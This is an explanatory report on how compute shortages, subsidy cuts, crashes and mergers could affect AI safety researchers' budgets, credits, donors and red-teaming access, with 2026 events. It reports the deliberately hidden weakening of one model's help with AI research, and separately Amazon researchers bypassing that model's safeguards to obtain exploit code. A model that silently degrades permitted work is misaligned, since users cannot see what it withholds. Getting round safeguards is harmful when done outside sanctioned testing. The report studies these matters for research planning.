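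Anthropic's accounts suggest that computing was scarce in the third quarter of 2026. About half of its $9.9 billion computing bill went on higher-cost short-term capacity. A large buyer that needed capacity quickly therefore paid more than usual, but the accounts don't show what a university would pay per hour to rent eight chips.

Supply is growing quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. In November it estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026, and it expected that growth to slow. Demand has also grown quickly. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times higher than a year earlier, even though it cut some prices. Some of this growth came at competitors' expense, so total demand for AI probably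 grew more slowly.

### Four possible shocks

Each of the following scenarios is conditional, and more than one could happen at once. The table gives the likely direction of each effect.

| Scenario | API prices | Hardware rental | Models on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity shortage | Higher, or unchanged with tighter limits | Higher | Fewer old and little-used models |
| End of subsidies | Smaller discounts, modest rises in list prices | Little change, or lower if training slows | Fewer free and loss-making models |
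| Crash with spare capacity | Lower at first, possibly higher later | Much lower | Some closed models close, downloaded ones remain |
| Merger or exit | Higher than under continued competition | Uncertain | Fewer overlapping models |

### Capacity shortage

In a shortage, customers want more tokens than the available chips can produce. Developers compete for extra chips, which raises rental prices, especially for short contracts. Universities then have to bid against companies that can spend billions of dollars in a quarter.

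API prices may respond more slowly. Anthropic kept cutting prices in the third quarter while paying extra for short-term computing, so its margin fell first. Developers can delay an increase for fear of losing customers, but probably not indefinitely if their competitors are also short of capacity. During a shortage, they would have good reason to remove discounts for requests that can wait, because those discounts help fill machines that would otherwise sit idle. If Google withdrew its half-price rate for Carbon, background grading would cost twice as much even if the standard price stayed the same.

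Companies can also ration access without raising prices. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans with OpenClaw, an outside agent tool, and moved that use to pay-by-token billing. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said that "capacity is a resource we manage thoughtfully" and that the company was prioritizing its own products and API customers. Safety researchers often write their own scaffolds, so a broad ban on outside tools could force them off subscriptions too.

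A shortage would also make it more expensive to keep old models available. Each one occupies machines that could run a newer model with more paying customers. Developers would probably retire the least-used models first, even if a few researchers still needed them.

Judging by Epoch AI's figures, a shortage could ease within a year or two as new chips arrive, but a study with a six-month grant could end before it does.

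### End of subsidies

Here investors refuse to keep funding losses. Companies look for products that lose money, and heavily used subscriptions are an obvious place to start. 许 reports in *补贴→Token计费→降价！OpenAI打响价格战，Token经济学拐点将至？* that Microsoft was losing an average of more than $20 a month per user on subscriptions to GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant. On June 1, 2026, Microsoft moved every Copilot plan to token-based billing.

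Free access could shrink too. In June Google stopped offering its Gemini command-line tool to users of its free coding assistant and to some paying subscribers, though customers with a paid API key could keep using it. Google still offers some models free through its API, but it may use what people send to improve its products, so the free tier is poorly suited to safety tests whose questions need to stay secret.

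API list prices would probably rise only modestly. A company with Anthropic's margins would not need to raise prices several-fold to cover serving costs, and customers could switch to an open model if it did. A less profitable developer might need a larger increase.

Discounts may increasingly go to customers who can commit to spending a lot. Kahn reports that Anthropic is steering business customers towards multi-year contracts that they can't cancel, which offer cheaper tokens in return for minimum spending. A university group that runs two large studies a year would struggle to make that commitment, so it could pay list price while businesses get lower rates. This gap would not appear in published price lists.

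The effect on hardware depends on where companies cut. Ending cheap subscriptions would reduce use and free some machines. If investors also forced developers to train fewer models, hardware rental prices could fall further. Researchers would then have fewer new models to study, and developers would have less money for models they give away.

### Crash with spare capacity

A crash would begin with a sharp fall in AI spending after companies had built or ordered the machines. Owners of idle chips would then cut rental prices, even if they never recovered what they paid for the chips, because any rent above the cost of power and maintenance would earn them something.

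The fall in prices could be steep because demand is concentrated. 许 cites figures from The Information showing that OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than half of about $2 trillion in future cloud commitments at Microsoft, Oracle, Google and Amazon. If either developer failed, a lot of capacity could come onto the market at once. Researchers might not be able to use all of it. Some of Anthropic's capacity is on Google's and Amazon's own chips, and a lab with software written for Nvidia chips would have to adapt that software to use them.

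Closed-model developers would face a different problem because they owe money for computing under long contracts, while their customers can often leave with little notice. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, while its November filing listed roughly $895 billion of purchase and lease commitments. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reported that Anthropic largely couldn't cancel the $518 billion of computing commitments it had disclosed by September.

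Anthropic would not necessarily run out of money quickly. Sacra puts Anthropic's cash, short-term investments and available credit at $146.6 billion at the end of September, before its stock-market listing. Payments due over the following 12 months were $69.8 billion. A smaller developer with less cash could fail much sooner.

API prices might well fall at first after a crash. A company with idle machines gains from any customer who pays more than it costs to run them, even if the company has large fixed debts. But low prices may not bring in enough revenue to pay those debts, and the company may then close products, sell itself or go bankrupt. If several competitors disappear, the survivors can charge more.

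A closed model could also become more expensive because fewer people use it. Suppose a developer must spend at least $1,000 an hour on machines to keep a model available, and customers buy a billion tokens an hour. The cost is $1 per million tokens. If a crash halves the rental price of the machines but reduces use by 90%, the developer spends $500 to produce 100 million tokens, and the cost rises to $5 per million. Retiring the model may then make more sense than raising its price fivefold.

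A crash could make work on existing open models much cheaper while ending studies of some closed ones. Researchers with downloaded weights could use the cheap hardware immediately, but spare chips wouldn't help those who need a closed model, because they don't have its weights.

### Merger or exit

A merger between two developers would remove some of the pressure that brought prices down in 2026. If Anthropic raises its prices today, it loses some customers to OpenAI. If the two were one company, it would keep the profit from those customers and so lose less by raising prices.

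Economists use a simple formula to estimate how much a merger strengthens this incentive. When the two products have similar prices, it is:

> upward pressure on price = share of lost customers who switch to the merger partner × partner's profit margin

Suppose 30% of the customers who left Anthropic would choose OpenAI, and OpenAI's margin were 85%. Multiplying these gives about 0.26, so a merger of the two companies would encourage Anthropic to raise prices about as much as a new cost equal to 26% of its price. This isn't a forecast of a 26% increase, because the 30% share is an assumption and the formula leaves out competitors' responses and any savings from the merger. Even so, high margins can make the loss of a close competitor costly for customers.

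Open-weight models would limit the price increase where they can do the same work. They would offer less protection for the most difficult tasks, which fewer models can do. Researchers studying one particular closed model have even less choice, so they would depend on business customers being able to switch.

The merged company would also have little reason to maintain two similar sets of models. It could save money by moving customers to one and retiring the other, even if researchers wanted to study the different safety problems in each. If a developer closed without a buyer, its API would close too. A buyer might keep the models running, or it might keep only the staff and chips.

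Consolidation could leave either more or less hardware available to rent. A merged company might need fewer chips than the two separate companies did and give some up. A cloud company that bought a developer might instead reserve more of its machines for its own models, leaving fewer to rent. Google is already an investor in Anthropic and one of its largest suppliers of computing, with a hosting commitment of at least $121.3 billion, and it also sells Gemini, which competes with Claude.

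## Who pays: company credits, donors and public computing

Researchers who can't pay for their own tokens and chips rely mainly on AI companies, donors and governments. Many of these funders have ties to the AI market, so a shock that changes prices could change research budgets at the same time.

### Company credits for safety research

OpenAI gives safety researchers up to $1,000 in API credits through its Researcher Access Program. The credits work on any of the company's public models and expire after 12 months. People at universities, research nonprofits and other research organisations can apply, and OpenAI is especially interested in applicants with little money. The topics include misuse, effects on society, and alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals people intend). OpenAI's 2025 list also included interpretability (how models work internally) and robustness, but neither is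 on the newer list in the *Researcher Access Program application*.

The agent run from the earlier worked example costs $3.94 on GPT-6.2 Astra. At that price, the largest grant, $1,000, would buy about 250 runs, less than a third of that 800-run study. It would buy about 1,000 runs on the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol.

The timetable is also slow for a field where a new flagship model can appear every few months. OpenAI reviews applications once a quarter and then takes four to six weeks to issue credits, so a researcher who just misses a deadline could wait more than four months. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the company doesn't top up a grant or transfer it when a researcher changes university, so the researcher has to apply again.

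Anthropic runs a similar scheme, the External Researcher Access Program, which gives free API credits for safety and alignment work. Participants can use only public models and must follow the normal usage rules. In 2024, applicants emailed the company a two- or three-sentence research plan, according to Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes*. They now fill in a form about their team and topic.

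Google has no credit scheme only for safety research, but its Gemini Academic Program lists safety evaluations among its preferred topics. Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* lists credits, of no stated amount, and higher rate limits for faculty, staff and doctoral students. Google reviews applications monthly and can withdraw the credits at its discretion. The programme was still running on these terms in June 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026), which keeps copies of Google's documentation. Applicants must belong to an academic institution or academic research organisation, so a nonprofit evaluator such as METR might not qualify.

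Researchers have complained about schemes like these. Stanford HAI's 2025 policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes well-intentioned researchers who had to either wait for unresponsive access programmes or risk losing their accounts. The underlying study covered company practices from when GPT-4 was a leading model, so response times may have improved since.

Companies spend much more on outside researchers who work with company staff than on those who only receive credits. Anthropic has taken more than 200 people through its Fellows Program since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from it. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* puts the computing budget at roughly $15,000 a month, on top of the weekly stipend. Over a four-month fellowship, the computing budget comes to about $60,000, or about 60 times OpenAI's largest credit grant. But fellows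 work on Anthropic's priorities under Anthropic's mentors, so the programme adds to safety research, but little of that research is independent.

### Larger programmes for scientists

AI companies are more generous to scientists who use AI as a tool. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, OpenAI promises free access for 100,000 researchers through 2027, starting with 10,000 in the summer of 2026. Axios reports that each place is roughly equivalent to a year's subscription at $200 a month. At that price, a place is worth about $2,400, more than twice OpenAI's largest safety grant, and all 100,000 would be worth about $240 million.

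Some safety researchers could get one of these places, since computer science is an eligible field. They would need to work at a selected university with high research activity, which rules out the nonprofit evaluators. The places also provide OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex rather than API credits. These tools are adequate for writing code or analysing results, but a safety experiment usually needs a fixed model, the researcher's own scaffold and hundreds of identical runs.

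Anthropic's science programme now offers up to $50,000 in API credits per project, while its terms in July 2026 allowed up to $20,000 over six months. At $1.97 per run, $50,000 would buy about 25,000 of the example runs on Claude Opus 5.5. The whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost less, about $40,000. Anthropic is also offering 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists at academic and nonprofit institutions.

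A safety project might qualify for the science credits, because the programme covers computer science. It would compete with work on drug discovery and genetics, which Anthropic has favoured so far. Red-teamers in the programme must still follow the usage policy.

Companies have a commercial reason to favour scientists over safety researchers. A biologist who makes a discovery with Claude is good publicity and may become a paying customer, whereas a safety researcher may publish something embarrassing. Still, companies give safety research more than credits. Besides covering the computing for Transluce's assessment, OpenAI has given money to a British grant fund for alignment. Companies can also share data that researchers couldn't buy with credits. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a spring 2026 pilot in which three outside institutions designed and ran their own studies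 of Claude usage data.

### What a credit costs the company

A company that gives away $1,000 of credits spends less than $1,000 to provide them. Anthropic spent about 15% of its revenue on serving customers in the first half of 2026, so at that average rate the credits would cost it about $150. If the company uses machines that would otherwise sit idle, the extra cost is little more than the electricity.

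When every machine is busy, the company has to turn away a paying customer to serve the researcher, so the grant costs it up to $1,000 in lost sales. That could be more than six times the grant's average cost, which gives the company a reason to cut credits just as API prices are rising for everyone else.

Safety credits are so small that companies would save little by cutting them. A thousand grants of $1,000 would total $1 million at list prices, while Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. The science programmes use far more capacity and are more likely to be cut. Safety researchers would more plausibly lose access gradually as prices rise, because OpenAI caps its grants in dollars. If prices doubled and the cap stayed at $1,000, the largest grant would buy about 125 runs on GPT-6.2 Astra instead of 250.

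After a crash, giving away credits would cost a company very little because its machines would be idle. But researchers might not get more credits if the company failed or no longer had staff to review applications.

### Donors whose wealth depends on AI

Nonprofit evaluators can't pay salaries with credits, so they also need money. Much of that money has come from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they will do the most good. Some of these donors became rich through technology companies and still hold shares in them.

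The writer Benjamin Todd warned in 2024 that a crash in AI shares could leave safety research short of money because some of its donors had invested in AI companies. He wrote that Good Ventures, a large philanthropic funder, appeared to hold a legacy investment in Meta, and that other donors had stakes in Anthropic. He didn't estimate what share of safety funding came from these donors.

Todd argued that a crash was fairly likely even if AI kept improving. Investors had paid for chips expecting AI revenue to grow extremely quickly, and they might sell if it failed to double in a year. He used stock option prices to estimate a 15% chance that shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, would fall by more than half within a year. One reader used a different measure from the same market and got about 5%. The gap shows how hard it is to estimate the chance of a rare event, but even 5% a year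 is high enough for a nonprofit to plan for.

Donors would probably lose money on their other investments at the same time, because shares and cryptocurrencies tend to fall together in a panic. Todd thought the donors' capital might halve and they would then give less. He also expected a crash to make people who had warned about AI look foolish for a while, which could make it harder to raise money from anyone else.

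Todd's precedent was the crypto crash of 2022, the year the exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder had been a major donor to effective altruist causes, including AI safety. Todd expected an AI crash to reduce funding less than the 2023 squeeze did. The comparison is imperfect because FTX failed almost overnight and its grantees lost that funder completely. Donors with shares in several AI companies would more likely lose some of their wealth than all of it.

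Some of Todd's readers thought donors should sell their AI shares, partly to remove the conflict of interest. Todd agreed that the conflict was worrying but replied that selling would not solve the funding problem, since the donors' other investments could fall too. Donors who sold would also have less to give if AI companies came to dominate the stock market, and he thought safety money might matter most then.

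This second point supports what investors in the movement call mission hedging, holding assets that gain value when the problem gets worse. If AI advances quickly, the shares rise and donors can pay for more safety work. If it slows, they have less money but more time. The hedge works badly if shares crash for financial reasons while the models keep improving, because researchers would still need to test new models and evaluators would still need to pay salaries, but with less money.

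### What Anthropic's stock listing changed

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, which greatly increased the money that could reach safety research. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic has separately pledged at least 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund (Rao, October 2026, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*). At a $1.5 trillion valuation, 5% is worth $75 billion.

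Even one per cent of the founders' pledge would be $1.12 billion, around 30 times the first round of the British alignment fund. But nobody outside the company knows how much will go to AI safety, or when. Charities in global health and animal welfare are also hoping for donations, according to Pollard. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

The value of the pledges also depends on the share price. If it halved from the offer price before the founders sold any shares, their $112 billion would fall to $56 billion. Pollard notes that AI shares have been volatile, with high borrowing costs and recent turmoil at Nvidia.

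The listing makes it easier for donors to protect themselves against a crash. Once any restrictions expire, they can sell shares on the open market and put the proceeds into cash or bonds. A nonprofit could then ask for several years' funding in advance. If donors keep their shares and give a little each year, the nonprofit's budget will continue to rise and fall with Anthropic's share price.

The money could also worsen an old conflict of interest, because Anthropic's founders and employees may soon be able to fund many of the organisations that test Anthropic's models.

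### Whether donor-funded evaluators are independent

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that many evaluators already have ties like these and that the public shouldn't regard them as independent. The paper examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations that had published an open letter saying AI companies should rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators when they let outsiders work inside the company.

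Bak-Coleman mapped the connections between AI companies, effective altruist charities and members of the forum. He repeatedly found that billionaires invest in AI companies and give to charities, the charities fund evaluators, and employees move among all three. Page Hedley, who runs an organisation called Guidelight, previously worked as a policy adviser at OpenAI and then at Longview Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder. A METR board member was once a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the map is incomplete and that a few members, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, don't fit the pattern.

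Bak-Coleman judges these ties by a standard from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which asks staff to consider whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less if every detail of a conflict were published. He thinks many people would. He asks how they would react if investors in BP and Shell funded a charity that paid for the groups inspecting oil companies.

Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, so they no longer profit personally when the shares rise, and that some former employees of AI companies have sold their shares or become critics of their old employers. He accepts that individuals may have good intentions, but says the funding structure still gives the public a reason to doubt the results.

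Both replies address personal greed better than they address the wider conflict of interest. A foundation that holds Anthropic shares has more to give away when Anthropic does well, even if nobody there gets richer, so its staff might hesitate to fund work that could badly damage the company. But the map shows only that connections exist, and Bak-Coleman doesn't identify a finding that an evaluator softened or withheld because of a donor. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports, which is some evidence that evaluators can resist pressure, though it doesn't show what other evaluators leave out.

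Any replacement funder would also bring problems. An evaluator that charged AI companies fees would depend on them more directly than one with a foundation grant. Government money is less tied to the companies' shareholders, but some public funds also accept company donations. Having several funders, none of which could close the organisation by leaving, would reduce conflicts of interest and offer some protection in a crash.

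### Public computing in the United States

Public programmes mostly give researchers time on hardware, which helps with open-weight models but doesn't pay for Claude or GPT. A few also provide API credits. The table compares what was on offer in 2026.

| Programme | What it provided in 2026 | Who could apply | Closed-model API use |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (US) | Computing for about 3 or 12 months | US academics, nonprofits, public agencies, some start-ups | Some, through company donations |
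| AI Research Resource (UK) | Up to 10,000 GPU hours, or far more in special calls | UK universities, companies and other organisations | No, hardware only |
| Alignment Project (UK) | No open round; 2025 grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million | Researchers from any discipline when open | Yes, API credits possible |
| CalCompute (California) | Nothing yet | Undecided | Undecided |
| EuroHPC (EU) | Time on supercomputers | Researchers in participating countries | No, hardware only |

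The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the US programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which combines federal supercomputers with donations from technology companies. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026, NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre. The money pays for a website, user support and coordination, so it should make NAIRR easier to use but won't buy much computing.

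Researchers apply to NAIRR for computing rather than money. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) describes the application as a form and a three-page document. NAIRR considers requests every month and usually decides by the end of the month after the deadline. A first allocation lasts about three months and is for testing code, while a full project gets about a year. Graduate students can apply with a letter from their adviser.

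The NAIRR Pilot's computing is much better than OpenAI's credits for studying open-weight models. The pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* set no upper limit on the computing a project could request in 2024, although reviewers could grant less. NAIRR has also supported the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service at Northeastern University that lets US researchers examine what happens inside large language models. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* says the service uses DeltaAI, a public supercomputer.

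NAIRR depends on companies for access to closed models. NSF lists an OpenAI commitment of up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and social effects. At current prices, the full amount would pay for more than 300 studies of 800 runs each on GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic promised API access to 10 researchers working on climate change, which doesn't help safety researchers. Microsoft committed $20 million in cloud credits and access to OpenAI models through its Azure service. UCR Research Computing's February 2026 guide, *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, still listed OpenAI and Anthropic credits as available.

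The companies made these commitments for the pilot. If they stopped donating, NAIRR would still have its federal supercomputers but would be much less useful for testing closed models. NAIRR also requires projects to publish their results, which could rule out some work on dangerous capabilities. An evaluator who finds a reliable way to get weapon-making instructions from a model may not want to publish the details.

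### The UK, California and the EU

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) offers free use of public supercomputers, mainly Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. According to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*, researchers at UK organisations can apply at any time for up to 10,000 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one hour on one graphics processor) over three months. At the $1.50 an hour implied by the earlier MLE-bench example, 10,000 hours would cost $15,000 to rent, though Isambard's chips would probably rent for more.

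Larger projects compete in occasional calls. In July 2026, the UK government's *AI open access call* offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours per project, from a total of up to 8 million. The priorities were sciences such as medicine, fusion and materials. AI safety was not one of them, though a proposal for new algorithms might have fitted under "AI for scientific discovery". Successful applicants got no money for staff, and the government can pause their access when it needs the machines for urgent national work.

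The UK is expanding AIRR with a new Cambridge supercomputer, Zenith, and a cloud service, according to the UK government's *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection*. The first cloud scheme, described in the UK government's *Cloud access call*, offered up to £400,000 of computing per project. It was open for only one week and only to small and medium-sized companies, so university researchers could not apply.

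Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave grants through its Alignment Project for research into keeping AI under human control. Recipients could also get cloud and API credits, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The project was therefore one of the few public programmes that could pay for salaries, hardware and closed models together. Amazon's cloud division promised £5 million in credits when the fund launched, Tech.eu reported in *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025).

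UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications for 60 grants, so roughly one in 13 succeeded. The fund had £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project. Some of that money came from AI companies, so a British researcher with one of these government-run grants may be funded by one of them. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also contributed.

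AISI announced in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer. It has since closed applications and says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. AISI hasn't linked the change to AI markets, but a researcher who had planned around the second round would still have lost the funding.

California has not yet built its public computing cluster, CalCompute. The law, reproduced by Counsel Stack, creates a 14-member group to design a state-owned cloud platform, preferably within the University of California. By January 1, 2027, the group must report on costs, possible funding and who should be allowed to use the platform. On December 1, 2026, StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) reported that the group was still preparing its assessment of the state's AI computing. The law takes effect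 only when the legislature funds it, and building a cluster would take much more money.

Some California colleges are building their own computing and AI products as alternatives to ChatGPT, while still buying from commercial providers, according to *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (Echelman, 2026). A college with its own chips could run safety studies on open-weight models without renting computing power, but it would have to replace those chips as models grew.

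The EU shares supercomputers through EuroHPC, which has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. Researchers can get free time on its machines, and a network of "AI Factories" supports people developing AI.

### How far the money would go

The effect of a shock on research depends on both funding and prices:

> runs affordable = money available for runs ÷ price per run

If a group's funding halves and API prices double, the group can afford only a quarter as many runs, such as 200 instead of 800. If its funding halves but hardware rental prices halve too, it can do as much open-weight work as before.

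The table applies this to four invented cases. A value of 1 means no change from today.

| Case | Funding | API price | Hardware rent | API runs | Open-weight work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage, donors give the same | 1 | 2 | 2 | ½ | ½ |
| Shortage, rising shares double donations | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Early in a crash | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| After a crash and several company failures | ½ | 2 | ½ | ¼ | 1 |

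Donors who hold AI shares could partly protect researchers from a shortage, because strong demand for AI tends to raise share prices as well as token prices. This helps only if those donors give more, and it does nothing for university groups without such donors. In the worst case for closed-model research, donors lose money in a crash, and then so many developers fail that the survivors can charge more.

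Governments give researchers free computing in hours, so a grant of 10,000 hours on Isambard would still provide 10,000 hours if rental prices doubled. Cloud and API credits have a fixed value in dollars or pounds, so they buy less when prices rise.

The simple calculation assumes that a group can cut all its costs in proportion, but staff are hard to cut quickly. Suppose a nonprofit has $100,000 and spends $40,000 on staff. The remaining $60,000 buys about 30,000 runs at $1.97 each. If its funding halves and it keeps its staff, it has $10,000 left for runs. If API prices also double, that buys about 2,500 runs, a twelfth of the original number.

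Open-weight work would suffer too. With hardware rents halved, the remaining $10,000 would still buy only a third as many computing hours as before. Cheap hardware after a crash would therefore fully make up for lost donations only if someone else paid the staff, as a university often does, or if the group let people go.

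## What fewer suppliers would mean for red-teaming

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave or to get past its safeguards. Even a group that can pay for its tokens and staff needs a supplier's permission to do this. If one company refuses, the group can often take its project to another, but mergers and failures would leave fewer companies to ask.

### Why red-teaming needs permission

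Red-teamers need many attempts because good safeguards rarely fail. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Those attempts resemble the misuse that the company's classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and replies for dangerous content, are meant to catch. A classifier can often identify the topic of a request but not the sender's purpose. An attacker might ask an AI to exploit a bug, but Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group points out in Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026) that the same request can be a key step in confirming that the bug is real and worth fixing.

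Researchers have to follow the same usage rules as other customers, even when the AI company pays for their tokens. Companies generally use automated systems to flag suspicious requests, and staff sometimes review the pattern. They can then block individual requests, warn the user or close the account. OpenAI tells safety researchers on its credit programme that they can appeal through its help centre if they think a warning or suspension was a mistake.

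Suppose a company flags one in ten of a tester's attempts and closes the account after 50 flags. The tester would lose access after about 500 attempts, and would have had only a 39% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts on average.

Researchers can also be charged for blocked requests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that, to disrupt coordinated attacks, the company charges for some requests it blocks before the model replies, including those stopped by its biology classifier. At Claude Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens, 1,000 such requests of 50,000 tokens each would cost $500 without a reply from Fable. The classifiers also check files and search results, so a researcher could trigger a block by uploading a collection of harmful prompts for analysis.

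### What a supplier can impose

A supplier with few competitors can charge more and also attach conditions that researchers would otherwise refuse. Some companies already require identity checks for their less restricted models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos 5.1, the less filtered version. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, told Begeek that even the looser vetted programmes gave inconsistent answers and had limits that changed almost daily. He said this was pushing serious researchers towards downloadable models.

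Suppliers can also require researchers to hand over data. Anthropic keeps Fable prompts and replies for 30 days to investigate attacks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations of Fable 5 because it didn't want to expose its private questions.

Some rules prohibit whole kinds of work. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay written the day after Fable 5's release, quotes a clause in Anthropic's consumer terms that prohibits using Claude to develop competing products, including by training AI models. The essay calls the clause "absurdly broad". Many safety experiments involve training a small model, and a researcher can't easily tell whether Anthropic would object to that.

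Competition probably protects researchers less from rules on red-teaming than from high prices. Businesses will switch suppliers to save money, but few would do so over a rule that mainly affects red-teamers.

### How the number of suppliers changes the odds

Suppose each supplier independently refuses a red-teaming project with probability 0.3. The chance that all *n* suppliers refuse is 0.3ⁿ, which is 0.24% with five suppliers and 9% with two. A study that compares models from different suppliers needs at least two to agree, and the chance of that falls from 97% with five suppliers to 49% with two.

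In practice, several suppliers can refuse for the same reason, such as a new law or a frightening incident. The last column of the table assumes a 10% chance of an event that makes every supplier refuse, while keeping each supplier's overall refusal rate at 30%.

| Suppliers | All refuse, independent decisions | At least two accept, independent decisions | All refuse, with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
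| 5 | 0.24% | 97% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 78% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 9% | 49% | 14.4% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 30% |

When suppliers' refusals share a cause, going from five suppliers to two raises the chance that all of them refuse by only about four percentage points. Having many suppliers gives much less protection in this case than when refusals are independent, so losing some of them matters less.

Another assumption in the model is that a merger leaves refusal rates unchanged. If two of the five independent suppliers merged and the new company refused every project that either of them would have refused, it would refuse 51% of projects, and the chance that all four remaining companies would refuse a project would be 1.4%. If it refused only the projects that both would have refused, that chance would stay at 0.24%.

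A group that wants to study one particular closed model still faces a 30% chance of refusal, however many other companies there are.

### The June 2026 access ban

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger filters and was open to the public, while Mythos went only to selected partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order applied inside and outside the United States, even to its foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

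The order used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's analysis, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known American use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model.

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable returned to users worldwide on July 1.

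A red-teaming result led to the ban. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found that all eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. This suggests that withdrawing Fable did little to keep that ability from attackers. But the government worried more generally that foreign adversaries could bypass the safeguards, and a test of one technique can't rule that out.

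Two days after the order, 54 security professionals and vendors signed an open letter asking the government to lift it. They argued that the order took useful tools away from defenders, and called for a transparent, scientific process for judging AI risks (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*).

During the ban, researchers who needed any capable model could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or a competitor, but those studying Fable itself had to wait, whatever their budget. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of approved customers in late June, after a request from the US government. The same government had led two competing companies to restrict their newest models. A third American supplier might have received a similar request, so a supplier in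 another country would have offered better protection against losing access.

The episode could also discourage researchers from reporting flaws, and companies from letting outsiders look for them, if even a minor flaw can cause everyone to lose access to a model. Anthropic responded by working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing safeguards. The scale rates each technique by how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A common scale could make overreactions less likely, but it could also lead the companies to restrict the same work at the same time, which would make their refusals less independent.

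Fable came back with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside government testers, and a share of the company's computing power. Government red-teamers therefore gained from the settlement, while ordinary researchers got a more restricted model.

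### Fable 5's limits on AI research

Anthropic had fallen out with many researchers before the ban. Fable 5's system card, the safety document published with the model, disclosed that Anthropic would secretly weaken Fable's help with building leading language models. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* quotes the original wording, whose examples included the infrastructure for training large models and AI chip design. By contrast, Fable openly passed blocked cybersecurity and biology requests to a weaker model.

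Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that the company didn't want to speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but the company thought the developers it worried about most would ignore the ban. It hid the limits because users can probe visible ones for weaknesses. According to a company statement that Willison reproduces, hidden limits could also be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false positives.

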